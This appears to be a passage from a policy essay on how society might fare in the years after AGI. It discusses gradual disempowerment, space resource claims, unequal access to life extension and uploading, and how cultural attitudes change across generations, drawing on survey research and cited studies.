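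Revenue from higher taxes on AI profits could replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the government for their income, which would give it more power over them. The government would also need their cooperation less, because it would depend less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people rely more on a political system that AI was also weakening.

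"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests limits on what AI systems may own, human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. It argues that measures limiting AI's influence would probably be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more it costs them. Countries that refused to adopt such rules could also become richer and stronger than those that did.

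In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out conflict and organised opposition, which have repeatedly changed how societies used new technologies. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major political upheaval, perhaps before the AI exists.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so the same protest would achieve less in year forty than in year two. That resistance makes an early political fight more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would win a later one. Governments may also have to prepare for AGI during unrest, when careful legislation is hardest.

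People can also keep power without working. Pensioners vote, own property and influence governments in most rich countries. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, partly because it already had strong institutions. It later put much of the oil money into a public investment fund. Norway is only a partial test of what would happen after AGI, because its government still needs workers and taxpayers. But its history supports setting up institutions before the new wealth arrives.

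It would also help if citizens owned shares in AI companies directly, with legal protection against seizure. A future government could cut an annual payment in one budget, but seizing shares from millions of people would be more visible and probably harder. Courts and police would still have to defend that property, so ownership alone wouldn't solve the problem. Governments could track the danger by publishing how much of their revenue comes from people's work and how many major decisions companies leave to AI.

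### Claims on space before anyone can use them

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't make clear whether a company may own what it mines. The United States passed a law recognising such ownership in 2015, and Luxembourg did so in 2017. The treaty created no body to divide up mining sites, and a country can leave with one year's notice. If the number of factories on the Moon doubled every year, it would double only once during that notice period.

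A small head start could decide who owns most of the solar system. Suppose two countries' space industries both double every year, and one starts three years earlier. The earlier industry would stay eight times as large as the other, and if both grew until they had used all the available material, it would hold 89% of that material. *How to make the future better* warns that such a lead could let one country or company dominate the rest without a war. The other countries might not become poorer in absolute terms, so they would have no obvious moment to object.

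The essay makes a case for delaying widespread mining and settlement to keep options open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary limits, or rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. Bostrom and Shulman likewise want to supplement the treaty with new agreements that would reduce the risk of conflict and of countries developing unsafe AI in a race for resources.

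Countries should find these limits easiest to accept now, while nobody has a large space industry to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new space agreements by around 2027, several years before the Metaculus median date for AGI. A total ban on mining would be a mistake, because engineers could learn a lot from small projects that wouldn't give anyone a decisive lead. Capping the share that any one country or company may claim would allow those projects while leaving most of the solar system for later generations to divide.

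### Unequal access to life extension and uploading

Because scanning would be slow and expensive, the first uploads would probably be very rich people, or people chosen by a government or AI company. They could copy themselves once computing became cheaper. If the law let each copy of a company's chief executive hold office or sit on a board, a few people could fill many powerful positions.

Life extension would change politics more slowly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists the first immortal beings among developments that could have extremely lasting effects. Death currently breaks up fortunes and removes rulers. A billion dollars growing at 5% a year becomes about $19 billion after sixty years. If the owner died after thirty years and the fortune was taxed at 40% and split equally among three heirs, each heir would have about $3.7 billion by the same date.

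The effect of life extension on dictators is less clear. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since most lose power in other ways. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because longer lives would make little difference to a weak ruler who is likely to face a coup but could greatly extend the rule of someone secure enough to die in office.

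As a precaution against much longer lives, governments could set fixed terms for judges and other officials who now serve for life. These limits would be useful even if no treatment ever arrived, and they would be much easier to pass before the people in those posts expected to live to 150. Life extension would give governments some warning, because human trials would take years. Uploading might give them only months, so they should agree in advance on how to choose who is uploaded first, perhaps by lottery among dying people who want it.

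A ten-year gap between first use and fair access has a precedent in medicine. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle had to choose which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis, because there were too few machines. In 1972, the US Congress extended public health insurance to nearly everyone with the disease. Access to a pill against ageing could widen in a similar way if factories can make it cheaply. Widening access to uploading would be much harder, because each new person would need months of scanning as well as hardware to run on.

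## Cultural arrangements for a short or a long gap

Legislatures can change a law in a year, but most adults keep the values they formed when they were young. If the gap after AGI is shorter than about thirty years, most adults throughout it will have grown up before AGI. In a longer gap, people who grew up with AGI will become the majority. Little has been written directly on culture in this period, so most conclusions about it are inferences from past changes in attitudes.

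### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views grow up. Sociologists call the second process *cohort replacement*. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 42% of Americans in 1972 wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. The share was 55% among those born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, though views within each of these groups had hardly changed.

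In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested how often adults change their minds. They used 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed each person three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Someone who really changes their mind between the first two interviews should repeat the new answer in the third, while someone who answered carelessly or in a passing mood is about as likely to return to the old answer as to repeat the new one.

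One question was whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If no change had lasted, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer by chance, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. On most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the share was no higher than 5% on any question. At a steady 1% every two years, about 5% of adults would change their minds on a given question in ten years and 22% in fifty.

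Four years may be too short to see slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found gradual change on 297 of 428 questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these changes averaged only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, a small fraction of the usual difference between two people. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, change during the surveys explained less than 10% of the lasting differences between adults.

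Attitudes to gay rights are the main exception. Big Think reports a study in which cohort replacement explained only a third of the change in American views on same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, finds that no other measured attitude in the United States has changed more. Adults can therefore change their minds quickly when an issue is prominent and political leaders change position too.

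People seem less likely to change their minds on subjects they avoid talking about. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. The harder a topic was to discuss, the more of the change came from new generations replacing older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that such beliefs may be central to how people see the world, and that people who avoid a subject rarely hear a reason to reconsider it. Whether an upload of someone's father is still their father will probably be hard to discuss too.

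### How many adults will have grown up with AGI

The table assumes that people become adults at 18 and die at 80, and that the population is stable.

| Years after AGI | Adults who turned 18 after AGI | Adults born after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 16% | 0% |
| 31 | 50% | 21% |
| 50 | 81% | 52% |

If emulation follows AGI within a year, nearly everyone who has to decide whether uploading means death or survival will have formed their beliefs before AGI. If life extension arrives after ten years, this will still be true of most people deciding whether to use it. After fifty years, when a self-sustaining space settlement might exist, more than half of adults will have been born after AGI.

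The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the table, because children are already growing up with weaker AI. Someone who turns 18 in 2031 was about nine when ChatGPT came out.

### Life extension and moral change

Life extension would slow the replacement of older generations by younger ones, and The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* argues that this could hold back moral progress. Birth rates would have to fall to avoid overpopulation, so fewer young people would arrive with new ideas. People who formed their morals a century earlier would stay in powerful positions and would tend to notice only the evidence that confirmed their views. Past societies accepted slavery, and ours is probably making serious mistakes that it can't yet see. Gyngell, who co-wrote the article, made the same case in a philosophy paper, *The ethics of human life extension*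 (2015), and added that a less adaptable species might be more likely to go extinct.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the delay. Suppose 70% of adults who grew up before AGI oppose letting uploads marry, but only 30% of those who turned 18 afterwards do. In the last two rows, nobody dies of old age from year 10 onwards, a much stronger effect than the first treatments are likely to have.

| Lifespans and births | Opponents lose their majority if nobody changes their mind | If opposition among the older group also falls by half a point a year |
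|---|---|---|
| People die at 80 | Year 31 | Year 20 |
| No deaths from old age after year 10, same number of births | Year 52 | Year 23 |
| No deaths from old age after year 10, half as many births | Year 76 | Year 23 |

Ending death from old age would delay the change by decades if nobody changed their mind. But if the older group shifted by even half a point a year, the delay would shrink to about three years. A shift of that size is about the most that Kiley and Vaisey's results allow on a typical question, and only if everyone who changed their mind moved in the same direction. The argument that longer lives would stop moral views from changing is therefore strongest for subjects that people never discuss.

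Some evidence suggests that older people do change their views. Danigelis (2007) used 25 American surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found significant changes in attitudes among people over 60 as well as those under 40. It is unclear whether a treatment that made brains biologically younger would also make people more open to new ideas.

Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reject the argument that life extension would cause social stagnation, along with other social objections to it. They respond to the fear of overpopulation by saying that withholding treatment would use living people as instruments for a demographic goal. The same reply works against letting people die so that opinions can change, especially since fixed terms of office could remove old people from power without anyone having to die.

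They also expect treatments to improve gradually, which would give societies time to adapt. That time would be shorter if AI compresses decades of research into ten years.

Unequal access to life extension could do more damage than slow turnover. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, argues that democracy depends on citizens taking one another's interests seriously, and that this is easier when their lives follow a similar course. Rich and poor people now attach similar meanings to turning 30 or 50. If the rich could expect to live to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something quite different to each group. Blake thinks the rich might come to see the poor as another kind of creature, though he doesn't consider this a decisive reason to reject life extension. The danger depends more on how long most people wait after the first treatment arrives than on how soon that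 treatment follows AGI.

### Uploads and settlers

Blake's argument probably applies even more strongly to uploads, who might never age and could meet copies of themselves. At Binder's top speed of five times human, ten calendar years would feel like fifty. At a thousand times, a friend's one-minute pause would feel like almost 17 hours. Uploads that fast could keep up with AI systems but would have little reason to wait for biological people, and the two groups would soon share fewer books, jokes and memories.

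Faster thinking might not change anyone's values much, though. If adults today change little over decades, an upload who experienced fifty years in ten calendar years might come out with nearly the same opinions. Copying could have a larger effect, because it could change the mix of values in a population in an afternoon, much faster than births and deaths do now. If a company made a thousand copies of one engineer and none of her colleagues, most uploads at the company would immediately share her values.

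Space settlement would let groups live apart, but it probably won't preserve pre-AGI culture. In a settlement founded thirty years after AGI, settlers aged 25 to 45 would all have become adults after AGI. They would also depend on robots for air and power. Groups that want to live with little AI have a better model in the Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America. They live among other Americans, run many of their own schools and decide as communities which technologies to accept.

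A distant settlement could still protect cultural variety. If people on Earth all relied on a few similar AI systems, settlers who trained their own could keep other ways of life going. But the founders would have unusual power over what their children learned, and a teenager on Mars who disagreed with them would have no other community nearby to join.

### When AI makes and selects culture

Gradual disempowerment could affect culture as well as politics. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of culture, such as writing songs, choosing which to repeat and teaching them to their children. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over these roles. One AI system can write an article, another can decide who sees it, and a third can summarise it for people who don't read the original. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or because AI systems are more likely to pass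 them on, even if they make people's lives worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that important values may be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda, and think societies may have to deliberately protect the conditions for reflection.

AI could also change culture faster than human authors do. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Just over half of the change they could link to time followed the author's year of birth more closely than the year of publication, which suggests that writers keep many of the habits they form when young. A company can replace an AI model within months, so if models wrote most fiction, literature could go through dozens of generations of authors while one generation of readers grew up.

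In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about political issues. The conversations moved opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. A month later, roughly two fifths of the shift remained among the participants who were contacted again. Research on settled attitudes would predict this fading, but these were single conversations, and many people now talk to AI every day.

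Yakura and colleagues found a subtler effect in recordings of talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers noticeably increased their use of words common in its output, such as "delve". This is weak evidence that people also adopt values from AI, but it does show that they pick up habits from it without being asked to.

Larger effects could be hard to detect. Kiley and Vaisey's method compares people with one another, so it would miss a shift that moved everyone equally in one direction. A randomised study could detect such a shift by asking some regular users to give up AI for a year, but the study would become harder to run as fewer people could manage without AI.

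If AI comes to shape what children believe, adults who grew up before AGI would slow the change. Long-lived people would remember how institutions worked before AI and could object when something valuable was disappearing. Gyngell treats the persistence of old views as a cost of life extension, but in this case it could be a protection. Whether slowing the change is good depends on which generation has the better values, which nobody can know in advance.

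### Choices for each length of gap

The table sorts some practical choices by the gap they suit. The sorting is a judgement, since nobody has tested these measures under AGI.

| Choice | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record human languages, crafts and writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit how AI companions may influence children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fit uploads into existing customs of marriage and mourning | Yes | At first | New customs will develop |
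| Replace long job training with short courses | Too late to help | Yes | Only at the start |
| Redesign schools for a life without paid work | No | Small trials | Yes |
| Support communities that live with little AI | No | Small trials | Yes |

**Education and work.** The value of job training depends on how long employers will need the skill. Suppose a four-year degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $20,000 a year. Over a forty-year career it returns $800,000, but if AI takes over the work ten years after graduation, the student only breaks even. A one-year course that cost $50,000 and raised earnings by $10,000 a year would return twice its cost in the same ten years.

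Schooling from age five to 18 takes thirteen years, so no child could complete a new curriculum within a ten-year gap. If the gap lasted fifty years, many adults might never have a job, and schools would need a purpose other than preparing people for work. Teaching children to check claims and argue without AI's help is worthwhile however long the gap lasts, because people will have to make large decisions on AI's advice.

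**Relationships with AI.** Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion. About a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Kiley and Vaisey found that Americans' views on whether other people can be trusted showed lasting change only up to about age 30. If a teenager comes to find people disappointing because an AI companion always agrees with them, that view could last for life. This is a reason to be stricter about children's AI companions than adults'.

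Adults need some protection too. In 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic conversation, and many users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight. Companies could give notice of such changes, and governments could forbid them from using a companion's affection to sell products or promote political views. These rules don't require anyone to decide whether love for an AI is real, a question that people raised with AI may answer differently.

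**Traditions.** Recording is cheap and urgent, because the people who learned a skill before AGI will die and new writing will increasingly mix human and AI work. But a recording doesn't keep a practice alive. Carpenters rebuild the Ise shrine in Japan every twenty years, which passes the skill to the next generation. The next rebuilding is due in 2033, so if AGI arrives around 2030, a fifty-year gap would include three. Each would depend on young people choosing to spend years learning something a robot could do. Public money for apprentices would therefore matter much more in a long gap than in a short one. Life extension would also help by giving masters more time to teach.

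### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend perhaps centuries considering what kind of future would be best before taking steps it couldn't reverse. Ordinary life and most research would continue in the meantime. Hanson's objection to a central power strong enough to stop change also applies to this proposal.

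If adults seldom change their minds on deep questions, as the evidence on attitudes suggests, fifty years of discussion among the same people might settle very little. At present lifespans, a century would replace the adult population about one and a half times. With radical life extension, it might replace only a minority of adults, so reflection would take much longer unless people became better at changing their minds. New generations could bring fresh views, but if AI systems had taught them most of what they believed, their agreement would be weak evidence that humanity had reached a good answer.

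AI could examine centuries' worth of arguments in a few months, but people would still need time to understand the conclusions and to test whether they would accept them without an AI urging them to. Separate groups could help by working with different AI systems and comparing the answers.

A gap of one or ten years is too short for a long reflection, but governments could still use it to postpone the few steps that would rule out later choices. Sending self-copying probes to other galaxies is the clearest example. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a one-year delay would put only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so waiting a century to decide would still leave almost all of them reachable.
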